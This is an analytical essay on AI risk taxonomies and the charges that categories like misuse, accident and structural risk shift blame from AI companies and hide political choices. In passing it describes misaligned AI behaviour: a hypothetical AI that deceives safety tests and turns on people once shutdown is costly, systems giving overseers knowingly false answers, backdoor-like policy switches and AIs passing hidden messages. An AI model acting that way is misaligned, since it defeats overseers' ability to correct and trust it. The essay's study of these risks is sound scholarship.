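# How Authors of AI Risk Taxonomies Answer the Charges of Shifting Blame and Hiding Politics

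## The risk categories and the two charges against them

A risk taxonomy sorts the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories. Researchers, AI companies and international panels write taxonomies mostly because different dangers call for different precautions. For example, a company has to screen its customers if it fears there are terrorists among them, and test its software if it fears a fault. Many taxonomies therefore sort dangers by how they come about: somebody uses an AI system to do damage, the system goes wrong by itself, or competition among companies and states pushes everybody into taking risks.

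Critics say that sorting risks this way shifts blame from AI companies to users or machines, and that it presents political choices as technical problems. The categories have changed names several times since the 2010s, and part of the dispute is about the names.

### The schemes

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI policy divided risks into two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with an AI system, for example by spreading realistic fake video to disrupt politics. Accident risk covers harm that nobody intended, whether or not anyone was careless. The usual example was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

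In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the AI governance scholars Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the division into misuse and accidents the prevailing approach and argued that it leaves out a great deal. They wrote that both categories tend to draw attention only to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises from incentives and relations among many actors rather than from one actor's intent or error. To identify a structural risk, they asked whether the risk would have fallen much if one agent had behaved differently. In a misuse case, that agent is the malicious individual, and in an accident, it may be an engineer who should have been more patient or more competent. With a structural risk, no such change in a single agent makes much difference. For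 example, if AI gets better at finding hidden missile submarines, nuclear states might fear losing the ability to retaliate and feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, even though nobody has misused anything and every system works as designed.

A four-part scheme followed from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the sources of catastrophe as follows:

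- Malicious use. In one of the paper's invented stories, extremists get hold of a leaked bioengineering model and design a virus with it.
- AI race, or competition that pushes companies and states to develop or deploy AI before it is safe. A company that puts profits before safety because it fears falling behind is an example.
- Organizational risks, which arise from how a company or agency manages a dangerous system. A laboratory with poor security might let a model leak; the comparison cases are Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle.
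- Rogue AIs, the popular name for the extreme case of misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. In another of the stories, a system plays along with every safety test and turns on people once shutting it down has become too costly.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the four causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, and in their conclusion they call them proximate causes. A proximate cause is the last significant cause before a harm, as opposed to the conditions that made it possible. The term fits the race category awkwardly, because the race comes at the start of the paper's own illustration. It leads a company to save money on security, the weak security leads to a leak, and the leak puts the model in malicious hands.

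Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and co-wrote its scheme. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, deal only with harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that matches highly skilled people across most non-physical work.) They name four areas. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be false. In mistakes, the system does not know that its outputs will do harm, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms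 among many people, organizations or AI systems that no change in one person's behavior, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. This test is almost unchanged from 2019. A race to the bottom on safety, which the paper mentions as a reason for common standards, seems to belong here. Shah and colleagues call the list "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and do not cover everything. They group together dangers that similar precautions would handle.

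The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, divides risks into three categories. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and flawed code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread deployment, such as falling demand for early-career writers. This last category is narrower than structural risk because it largely leaves out why companies hurried to deploy AI.

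The newest scheme comes from a program that Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge lead together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, divides risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure (for example, slow effects on jobs and schooling), and catastrophic or existential dangers. It sorts them by impact, so a false news story belongs under information integrity whether a propagandist ordered it or a chatbot made it up. Apart from the first area, a reader can therefore infer little from the category about who or what caused the harm.

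The other schemes line up fairly well.

| Scheme | Somebody intends the harm | A system or organization goes wrong | Incentives or wide effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident/misuse pair, 2010s | misuse | accident | (none) |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | misuse | accident | structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | malicious use | organizational risks, rogue AIs | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | misuse | misalignment, mistakes | structural risks |
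| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | malicious use | malfunctions | systemic risks |

The current taxonomies are the two 2026 reports and DeepMind's 2025 scheme. None of the three has a category called "accident". All of them still have a category for misuse, under one name or another, and one for harm that spreads through society. Only the 2023 scheme has a category for how an AI company runs itself.

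### The charge about blame

The blame-shifting charge is that the risk categories direct blame away from AI companies. In its strongest form, the charge is that classifying a harm as misuse blames the user, classifying it as misalignment blames the machine, and classifying it as an accident or a structural risk blames nobody. On this view, no category treats the company that built, sold and profited from the system as the wrongdoer.

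DeepMind's definitions are open to this reading. In three of the four areas, they present the developer as a party whose intentions someone or something else has thwarted, and the paper's diagram describes structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault". A company might release a system it knows to be unreliable, because the market rewards an early release. If the system then does damage, the definitions classify the harm by what the user or the system did last, regardless of what the company knew. It also matters that an AI company wrote the definitions.

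Critics have made the charge of shifting blame against both the categories themselves and a wider way of talking about AI harms. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing risks into accidents and misuse, arguing that calling a disaster an accident absolves those who researched, developed or deployed the technology. (X-risk is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that talk of individual conduct lets companies and governments avoid responsibility. They cite the line under ChatGPT that warns of mistakes and asks people to check important information, which passes the work of verification to the user. They also cite Replika, a companion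 app whose makers warn that the AI is not equipped to give advice and, according to the article, had not yet put an effective age check in place.

Maitra and colleagues do not claim that users are blameless, and they think courts were right to penalize lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented. They worry that, because public attention is limited, stories about careless individuals leave little room for stories about companies and laws. They cite studies from the climate debate to support this and do not discuss any risk taxonomy. Using their argument to criticize the word "misuse" in a technical paper therefore requires assuming that the word affects readers much as a disclaimer affects customers. That may well be true, but neither they nor Krueger tested it.

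### The charge about politics

Depoliticization means presenting a matter that people could contest and decide as technical, inevitable or nobody's choice. The charge is that the taxonomies do this to AI. Before anyone can misuse a system, or the system can misbehave, some people have decided to build it, how fast, and with what data and electricity, without asking most of the people it will affect. A list of hazards starts after these decisions, so readers come away with tasks for engineers and security staff and the impression that building the system was never in question.

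Critics can find support in the taxonomies. Hendrycks and colleagues call the control of AI "an inherent problem with this technology" and say it needs a greater share of technical work than the other three sources of risk. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their paper because a developer can do much less about them. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The stated reasons are that the newer edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and is meant to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations panel. A critic would answer that the choice of scope is itself political, and that the dropped subjects are ones on which citizens already have laws and grievances.

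Maitra and colleagues also make this charge. They write that moral talk about how individuals should use AI often crowds out political talk about what companies may sell and what governments should forbid, and that whoever frames the causes of a harm also influences which remedies get priority. Here too, they are criticizing public debate in general. Krueger came closer to criticizing the schemes in the discussion under his post. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, had drawn a chart of how AGI might go wrong that included people's failure to follow a manual for building it safely. Krueger objected to the chart's assumption that someone would write such a manual, since people could agree not to develop AGI at all.

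### Four senses of responsibility

Much of the dispute is about what "responsible" means, and a traffic accident can show the different senses of the word. Suppose a carmaker learns that the brakes on one of its models sometimes fail to grip, and tells nobody. A drunk man drives one of these cars home and kills a cyclist. Investigators conclude that a sober driver would have stopped in time even with the bad brakes, and that the drunk driver would have stopped in time with good ones.

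Both the drink and the brakes caused the death, since without either one the cyclist would be alive. The proximate cause is the driver's late reaction.

Blame is a judgment of people's conduct that depends on what they knew and could have done. Here the driver and the carmaker are both to blame, and the driver's guilt does not reduce the carmaker's. If the carmaker could not have discovered the fault, the brakes would still be a cause of the death, but the carmaker would not be to blame.

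Liability is legal responsibility, which can mean having to pay or go to prison. It does not always match blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it took every care. A carmaker that hid a fault, on the other hand, may avoid paying because the time limit for a claim has passed.

The duty to prevent concerns future harm, whereas blame and liability concern harm that has already happened. The carmaker had a duty to recall the cars before anyone crashed, and after a crash it still has that duty for every other car with the same brakes. People who caused nothing can also have this duty, such as officials who could order the recall.

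If the police file the case under "drunk driving", they correctly identify the proximate cause and make no claim about the other three matters. Defenders of the taxonomies can rely heavily on this point. But if the police stop there, nobody inspects the brakes, and critics fear the taxonomies will have the same effect.

When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators at first blamed its brittle vision software, as one would expect of people who think in terms of technical accidents. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting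 the project. The case supports the critics, since the familiar category first led people to look for the cause in the wrong place. It also shows Zwetsloot and Dafoe using their own taxonomy to draw attention to the company's role.

### The replies

Five replies to the charges need testing.

- The categories sort causes, and a cause is not the same thing as a culprit. The proximate causes of Hendrycks and colleagues and DeepMind's grouping by precaution both support this.
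- The words do not excuse anyone. People blame companies for accidents all the time.
- The authors of the taxonomies give developers duties to prevent misuse and to align their systems. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to bear legal liability for the actions of their AIs.
- Company conduct has categories of its own, namely the AI race and organizational risks.
- Politics is not left out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that safety is a political challenge as well as a technical one.

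Few of these replies were first written to answer critics. One exception is the reply about words, which Byrnes and Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's scheme, made directly to Krueger in the comments under his post. The others come from passages written for other purposes, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe published theirs four years before Krueger complained. Hendrycks and colleagues answer common objections in an appendix, including the worry that attention to catastrophes will draw attention away from today's harms. They reply that people can work on both at once and that the two are connected, but they do not say whose objection it was.

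## Sorting by cause and sorting by responsibility

The reply that a cause is not the same as a culprit comes down to a short argument:

1. Each category in a risk taxonomy stands for a proximate cause of harm.
2. The proximate cause of a harm does not settle who is to blame for it.
3. Therefore, putting a harm into a category does not assign blame for it.

This argument is a reconstruction from passages that do not respond to critics. The first premise borrows the term "proximate causes" from Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not discuss blame where they use it. They cite an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the idea of sorting by kind of cause. *TASRA*, by the Berkeley AI researchers Critch and Russell (2023), describes that scheme as sorting dangers by whether they arise intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment, and by whether they do so before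 or after deployment. An accident investigator would begin with much the same questions.

Shah and colleagues group dangers by the precautions they require, so they sort by abstract features, such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks. They separate misuse from misalignment because stopping hostile people takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI. Their definitions do refer to causes, however. For example, a system might joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. If nobody told the system about the funeral, the harm counts as a mistake, because its cause lies outside the system. If the cause lies in the system or its training, the harm counts as misalignment.

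Sorting risks by cause is meant to help choose precautions against harm that has not happened yet. It therefore has little to do with blame, but it does affect who has a duty to prevent the harm, because choosing the precautions largely determines who must take them. Structural risks, for example, often need new norms or institutions, as Shah and colleagues note, which leaves much of the work to others besides AI developers.

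### Whether the categories name the last cause

The word "proximate" fits only some of the categories in the 2023 scheme, and it fits organizational risks no better than it fits the AI race. To show how their four sources of risk can combine, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that works under heavy competition, has poor safety habits, and mistakes gains in general ability for gains in safety. More capable models arrive sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control them, and the faster pace intensifies the competition. Eventually someone releases a powerful system that escapes control. Only the system's behavior is a proximate cause, since the competition and the poor habits came long before.

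In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues call the four items "risk sources that warrant intervention". This description is more accurate because a regulator can intervene in a race or in a company's habits even though neither is the last thing to happen before the harm.

The difference matters because a scheme that kept strictly to proximate causes would be open to an objection, mainly about policy, that Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised in 2019. They argue that people who look only at the last step in a causal chain come up with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals, while the whole chain offers many more places to intervene. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not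 at all. On one prominent but still debated reading, the railways helped to cause a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Distinguishing causes from culprits does not answer this objection. Even if the word "misuse" never made anyone think worse of a user or better of a company, classifying every AI-assisted fraud as misuse could still lead a government to spend its whole budget on catching fraudsters and overlook the important question of why the systems were so helpful to them.

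Sorting risks by their deeper causes can make categories hard to define. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes in a footnote that a category for risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Incentives of some sort lie behind nearly every harm, including many crimes, so the structural category could end up containing every risk on the list. The last step before a harm is usually easier to identify, which is a fair reason to start the analysis there but doesn't justify ignoring deeper causes.

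### Fault inside the definitions

The claim that a proximate cause does not settle blame is sound, as the drunk driver and the faulty brakes showed, but some of the categories contain more than a cause. Anyone who files a case under "malicious use" is saying that somebody meant to do damage, which is most of what people need in order to blame him. Like "murder" in a report on a death, the term gives a cause but also implies a culprit, whereas "drowning" would leave open whether anyone did wrong.

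Still, a finding of murder does not clear the guard who left the gate open. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than intended, that putting a harm into a category may blame somebody but does not clear anybody else. This is nearly as good for the defenders, because critics mostly object to the company escaping blame and seldom to blaming a hacker for a hack. However, the weaker conclusion is only about what the categories mean. Experiments would have to test whether people who hear "misuse" in fact go easier on the company.

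DeepMind's paper fails even this weaker test at one point. Its diagram of structural risks includes the phrase "no single agent is at fault", which clears people of blame. That phrase does not follow from the definition in the text, which depends only on whether a change in one person or one system would have prevented the harm. Suppose two factories on the same river each dump enough poison to kill all the fish. Stopping only one of them would not have saved the fish, but both are plainly to blame.

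The same can happen with AI. If five companies release unsafe systems and any one system would have been enough to cause the disaster, no company could have prevented it alone, but each acted wrongly. Shah himself had remarked in 2023, under Krueger's post, that "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The diagram reintroduces that suggestion, which the definition avoids.

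A less obvious problem is that the diagram has no place for a developer with bad intent. The adversary is either the user or the AI, and the other two areas have no adversary. Misuse and misalignment both require harm against the developer's intent, so neither covers a developer that means harm or knowingly builds a system for a client who does. This omission is reasonable for Shah and colleagues, who were planning a developer's own precautions and did not have to cover the developer's own bad intent. But a government adopting the plan would have to add an area for the developer.

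### Whether the precautions really differ

DeepMind's grouping depends on the engineering claim that hostile people and hostile machines call for different precautions. A few months before the paper came out, Richard Ngo (2024) argued nearly the opposite in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI and offered as a provocation. He noted that speakers at the event disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk but all took the categories of misuse and misalignment for granted. He proposed dropping the distinction between the two.

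Ngo's reason is that AI systems are turning from tools into agents, which act on their own over longer periods. Someone who wants to misuse an agent will mostly give it a goal and leave it to act. From then on, the agent will behave much as it would if it had chosen the goal itself. The two cases differ only in how the agent got its goal, and Ngo doubts that this is the right place to draw the line.

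Ngo gave several examples of technical work that guards against both misalignment and misuse. A company has to monitor what its AI does to guard against misalignment and what its users do with the AI to guard against misuse, so much of the equipment is the same. Researchers worry that a system might behave well for a long time and then switch to a quite different policy. Detecting this in advance resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted in a model, because in both cases some inputs would radically change the system's behavior. Researchers also worry that AIs might pass each other hidden messages that set off bad behavior. Ngo compared this to jailbreaking, in which usually a person writes an input that gets a system past its safeguards.

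DeepMind's own list of precautions partly supports him. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access restrictions against misuse, and recommend them again as a second line of defense against misalignment, on the principle of treating the AI as an untrusted insider. The first line of defense against misalignment is to train the system to have the right aims, which includes finding ways to judge its work when it can do things its human overseers cannot. This has no obvious counterpart among the precautions against misuse, and a company could do it perfectly and still sell the system to a terrorist.

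Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, go further and argue that the two aims can conflict. They think many current techniques for aligning AI systems, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also useful to people who want something terrible. They add that alignment need not have this effect in principle. To reduce the danger of misuse, they suggest robustness, AI control (measures that keep a system from doing harm whatever its aims) and above all good governance. Robustness and control are close to the shared work that Ngo describes, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. A company can mostly ignore whether the threat is a person or a machine when it chooses how to monitor its systems, but not when it chooses how to train them.

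Ngo's argument about governance is the more damaging one for DeepMind's grouping. He argues that the right precaution against misuse depends on who the misuser is. Someone who fears that terrorists will build bioweapons has reason to oppose the free release of powerful models. But Ngo says the worst bioweapons probably have come, or would come, from states. States will have the AI whether or not anybody releases it, and in that case free release might help the defenders. Likewise, a misaligned system running on a lone server in the Bahamas, one that an AI company has deployed to a million people, and one spread through a major military are very different threats.

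Ngo therefore suggested sorting by "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and corporations that break the law. Coalitions range from small ones, which concern people who worry about AI spreading too widely, to large ones, which concern those who worry about AI in too few hands. Ngo suspected that the two American parties would come to fear opposite ends of this range, and he wanted an approach that covered both. He admitted that he had no clear classification of coalitions.

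On blame, the proposal has the clear advantage that a company can be the wrongdoer, but it also has two weaknesses. Ngo says that most technical and governance work doesn't require knowing who is in charge inside a coalition, whether humans or AIs. That may be true for people trying to stop the coalition, but a court that has to punish somebody afterward needs to know who was in charge. The other weakness is that a coalition has to be grabbing power, so the proposal leaves out companies that are merely careless about safety, and carelessness is what most of the critics accuse AI companies of.

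### One story, sorted several ways

In their chapter on organizational risks, Hendrycks and colleagues tell a fictional story called "Weak Safety Culture". An AI company has hired a chief risk officer only because a regulation requires one. When the executives consider training a new model, the officer warns that the previous one already showed worrying hacking abilities and that the company's safeguards are not robust enough for a much more capable successor. The others reply that the safeguards work well, that competitors do much less, and that research will have improved the safeguards by the time of release. The officer reluctantly signs off.

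A few months after the release, police arrest a hacker who used the model to try to break into a large bank. He had little experience and failed, but he got further than any hacker before him. The company blocks that particular kind of help and changes nothing fundamental. Then it considers an even larger model. The officer asks for a delay, and the chief executive answers that things turned out fine the last time. The officer resigns and says nothing in public, because every employee had to sign a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor approves the plan. A month after the company releases its most capable model yet, news breaks that terrorists have used it to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets.

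The proximate cause is the terrorists' break-in, so by the paper's definitions the story belongs under malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under organizational risks instead. They had good reason, since the executives are the more interesting part of the story, and in the same chapter they write that it should be clear "where the ultimate responsibility lies" for all decisions, so that executives can be held to account. But this means they chose the category by whose conduct mattered most, not by proximate cause. The story therefore counts in their favor, since they were clearly not trying to protect companies, but it also counts against the argument that their categories are only proximate causes.

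Their label for organizational causes, "accidental", fits the story badly, because at each meeting people who had heard a specific warning decided to go ahead. Krueger objects to the word "accident" in cases like this.

On DeepMind's scheme, the theft is misuse, because users instructed the system to do harm that the developer did not want. It does not seem to count as structural, since the chief executive could have prevented it by changing course. But the executives mention competitors who have done much less about safety. If one of them had been selling an equally capable model, the terrorists could have used that instead. A delay would not have prevented the theft, which would then also count as structural, even though the chief executive's conduct would be no better.

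Classifying the theft as misuse does lead to the right precaution. Shah and colleagues want developers to attack their own safeguards and strengthen them if the attacks succeed, which is close to what the risk officer asked for. But the scheme doesn't help explain why a company that had this advice ignored it.

Critch and Russell call *TASRA* a taxonomy based on accountability. They classify each risk by whose actions led to it, whether those people acted as one body, and whether they acted deliberately. The taxonomy covers only society-wide harm. It is a decision tree modeled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they haven't missed any way a machine could fail. The analyst answers a series of questions about the people who created the AI and stops at the first answer that determines the type of risk.

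| Question about the AI's creators | Answer | Type of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for the technology? | no | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | no | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | no | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | no | 4. Willful indifference |
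| Are they mainly state actors? | no | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| Are they mainly state actors? | yes | 6. State weaponization |

Critch and Russell chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. They do not claim that completeness alone makes a list useful. They point out that sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, without teaching anything.

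In "Weak Safety Culture", one company built the model, and it presumably expected a major impact from the most capable system it had ever made. The third question, whether the company expected a substantial risk, is harder. Its first risk officer did and said so, but its chief executive was sure that things would work out. If a company expects only what its leaders sincerely believe, this one did not expect the risk, and the theft falls under "worse than expected", along with well-meant products that go wrong. That would reward executives for refusing to listen. If a company also expects what its own risk officer has told it to expect, the theft is a case of willful indifference, since nobody at the company intended harm.

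Critch and Russell's discussion of willful indifference favors this second answer. They describe companies in which some employees detect a risk but can hardly change anything, because the current strategy is so profitable. In their own story, a company called X-corp has an automated testing system that learns to attract users by getting them to cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Worried employees complain, but it never seems to be a convenient time for major changes. An outside audit finds no proof, because the testing system is too opaque to analyze and no rule requires the company to make it intelligible. The executives in "Weak Safety Culture" had less excuse than X-corp, because a hacker had just demonstrated the danger on a bank.

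*TASRA* has an advantage here because it makes the analyst ask what the company knew, and blame depends heavily on knowledge. It also points to a different remedy. To counter willful indifference, Critch and Russell want outsiders to examine AI companies continually, as outsiders already examine food and drug companies. A risk officer inside the company has too little power against its executives, as the story shows.

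But the tree now leaves out the terrorists, because all its questions are about the AI's creators and the terrorists created nothing. The tree is not entirely consistent about who counts as a creator. Critch and Russell illustrate criminal weaponization with delivery drones that somebody might convert to carry explosives, and that person is usually not the drone's designer. If converting or redirecting a system makes someone a creator, the theft counts as criminal weaponization, and the tree leaves out the executives instead.

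This happens because each harm gets only one type, while several people can share the blame for it. An analyst using such a tree would have to choose between the drunk driver and the carmaker. If each harm may have only one type, sorting by responsibility rules out other culprits, possibly wrongly, whereas sorting by cause leaves open whether there are any. An analyst could avoid the problem by going through the questions once for each party, the terrorists as well as the company, though nothing in *TASRA* calls for this.

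Sorting by responsibility still leaves a category where nobody in particular is to blame. The first type in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* covers harm from technology with no single accountable creator. One of their examples is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. They write in their conclusion that such harms may have no single party "that primarily qualifies as blameworthy". A critic who rejects structural risk as an excuse for companies should be just as wary of *TASRA*'s first type.

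### From cause to responsibility in a database

The largest attempt to sort AI risks by cause comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from other people's taxonomies and have kept adding to the collection. By the version of March 2026, it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They coded each risk, as far as its description allowed, by three factors:

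- Entity, meaning whether a decision or action by humans or by an AI system caused the risk.
- Intent, meaning whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing, meaning whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each factor also has an "other" code for mixed or unclear cases.

They managed to code 1,480 of the risks in this way. For another 136, the original descriptions did not contain enough information.

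The most important feature of this coding for the dispute about blame is that "human" covers everybody, from terrorists to chief executives. The theft in "Weak Safety Culture" would probably be coded as human, intentional and after deployment, the same as a lone swindler who uses a chatbot to write scam emails. The code would not record the meetings at the company. If a coder decided that the executives' choice was the real cause, the entity would still be "human", and the intent would depend on what the executives expected. Under this definition, an outcome that someone expects in pursuing a goal counts as intentional even if they do not want it. A company that foresaw the theft and released the model for the money would therefore get the same code as the thieves. That is harsher on the company than *TASRA*, which has a separate, milder type for such cases.

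Slattery and colleagues call the scheme "a descriptive framework" for recording how existing taxonomies attribute the sources of risk. They add that it is a simplification, since many risks come from human decisions and AI behavior together. They coded about 21 percent of the risks as "other" because the attribution was unclear or explicitly involved both. They offer these caveats about accuracy and do not say that the codes aren't judgments of responsibility. Still, given these caveats, a critic who counts the risks coded "AI" and "human" learns how existing taxonomies describe risks, not who causes the harm, let alone who should answer for it.

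A small change in definition can turn a classification of causes into one of blame. *Astra* (2026), a later framework for assessing AI risks, uses the same three factors but defines the entity as the one "responsible for the risk". If a failure is intrinsic to the design, for example because a public digital tool is poorly adapted to local conditions, the responsible entity is the AI system. If somebody deliberately makes deepfakes, it is the end user. Neither rule assigns responsibility to the developer, whose part appears only under timing, where training and gaps in the data count as the development stage.

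For example, *Astra* mentions a healthcare bot that spreads misinformation because of poor data. An analyst would record that the problem began in development and that the AI system was responsible for it, without mentioning whoever chose the data. The definition may use "responsible" to mean only "causing", as when people say that a storm was responsible for a power cut. But a hospital that looked up who was responsible for the bot's misinformation would find "AI System", and it cannot sue an AI system.

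## What "accident" and "misuse" imply about blame

An analyst can classify a harm as "misuse" without clearing the company of blame, but readers may still conclude that the company did nothing wrong. Byrnes and Shah replied that the words do not excuse anyone, which is a claim about what readers infer. They made this reply on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, under a post by Krueger. That thread seems to be the only place where a critic argued directly with someone who later wrote one of the taxonomies. Shah was discussing the older categories of accident and misuse, so his remarks do not defend the four areas he later helped define.

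### What Krueger objected to

Krueger believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Unless governments step in, he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, because other people bear much of the harm when things go wrong. If that ends in disaster, he thinks "accident" would wrongly make it sound unpredictable, when the people involved should have known better and some almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" would wrongly make it sound as if a supervillain had set out to destroy the world. He writes that almost nobody wants to do that, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

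The misuser in this argument is the developer. The taxonomies nearly always mean somebody else, such as extremists with a leaked model, and the word fits extremists well enough. This part of his complaint therefore does not carry over to the taxonomies as it stands. But he also points to a gap between the two words, and criminal lawyers have names for what falls into it. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that wipes a hospital's patient records. The company may have

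- wanted the records gone (purpose),
- wanted only the revenue, but been practically certain that something like this would happen (knowledge),
- known of a serious risk and taken it without good reason (recklessness),
- overlooked a risk that a careful company would have noticed (negligence), or
- taken every reasonable care (a blameless accident).

If a taxonomy sorts harms only by whether anybody intended them, every unintended harm counts as an accident. Executives who ignored a warning then fall into the same category as executives who could not have been warned.

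Rob Bensinger, another commenter, defended this division between bad outcomes the developers intended and those they did not. Krueger asked him whether "intended" meant that they sought the outcome or merely that they could have predicted it, and told Byrnes that a known side effect is not an accident. Bensinger had argued for ignoring such differences. If somebody tries to become dictator with an AI he cannot control, he said, the disaster will unfold much like any other loss of control, so the person's wishes hardly matter. That is a good reason to class the would-be dictator's case as an accident when predicting or preventing disasters, but not when deciding how much he is to blame.

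### The replies about words

Shah replied that when a product is involved, calling something an accident makes people ask why the maker did not deal with the problem. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded blameless, though he agreed that "accident" does too when no product is involved.

Krueger called this a good point and said he could see a rhetorical argument against "structural", though he still thought it often described reality better. He then raised a different worry, that people who hear "accident" will think AI developers just need to be more careful and will overlook the incentives that push them toward less caution. In the post, he feared that the word excuses developers, but here he feared that it leaves the remedy entirely to them. Both could be true, since blame for harm and the duty to prevent it are different,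 but naming the careless company would fix only the first problem.

Byrnes could not see how the word "accident" absolves anybody. He imagined a man whose friends dare him to drive for 20 seconds with his eyes closed and who accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA. He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu answered that people who work on road safety are giving up the word because it sounds like what a child says to escape blame for breaking a vase. Byrnes replied that the parents will probably say "you should have been more careful", accepting that it was an accident but still blaming the child. He conceded that a *Forbes* article supported Coutu, but he trusted his own experience of the word more.

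These examples show that a person can call something an accident and still blame somebody for it. The defenders need to show slightly more, because in each example the listener already knows who was careless or can read the findings of an inquiry. Someone who reads "accident" as a heading in a list of future dangers has only the word itself to judge by. Byrnes and Coutu also agreed that calling something an accident implies less blame than calling it deliberate, and disagreed mainly about how much less.

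Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for others, and that people would argue about developers' psychology instead of looking at the AI. He disliked "accident" because it sounds minor, since people use it for breaking a plate. His objection to "recklessness" makes sense for a list of dangers that engineers will read in advance. It has less force after a disaster, when an inquiry has to establish what the developers knew. In law, a person can also be negligent without feeling negligent.

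Some people prefer "accident" because they want a stricter attitude to AI companies. *Proposal*, a forum post from May 2023, recommends describing the danger of unaligned AI as an accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident. It argues that society does not settle for an expert's brilliant safety plan or the maker's good intentions when it comes to heavy machinery. The post also describes a hypothetical newcomer who hears that AI might kill everyone and keeps assuming that somebody must be misusing it. Byrnes had already told Krueger that the people he talks to often keep thinking of a villain even after he has corrected them many times. Such speakers use "accident" to rule out a villain, but they have only their own impressions of whether it also makes the company look innocent.

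Krueger later added to his post that "accident" can mean a result that nobody deliberately chose, but that people don't usually use it that way. He also said he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy, more than to the words themselves. In the comments he allowed that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about how machine learning systems can go wrong. He also agreed, up to a point, that "misuse" still describes people who do bad things with an AI that obeys them. But he wanted to keep the focus on human extinction, because he thought lesser misdeeds easily become too political and make it harder for people to coordinate.

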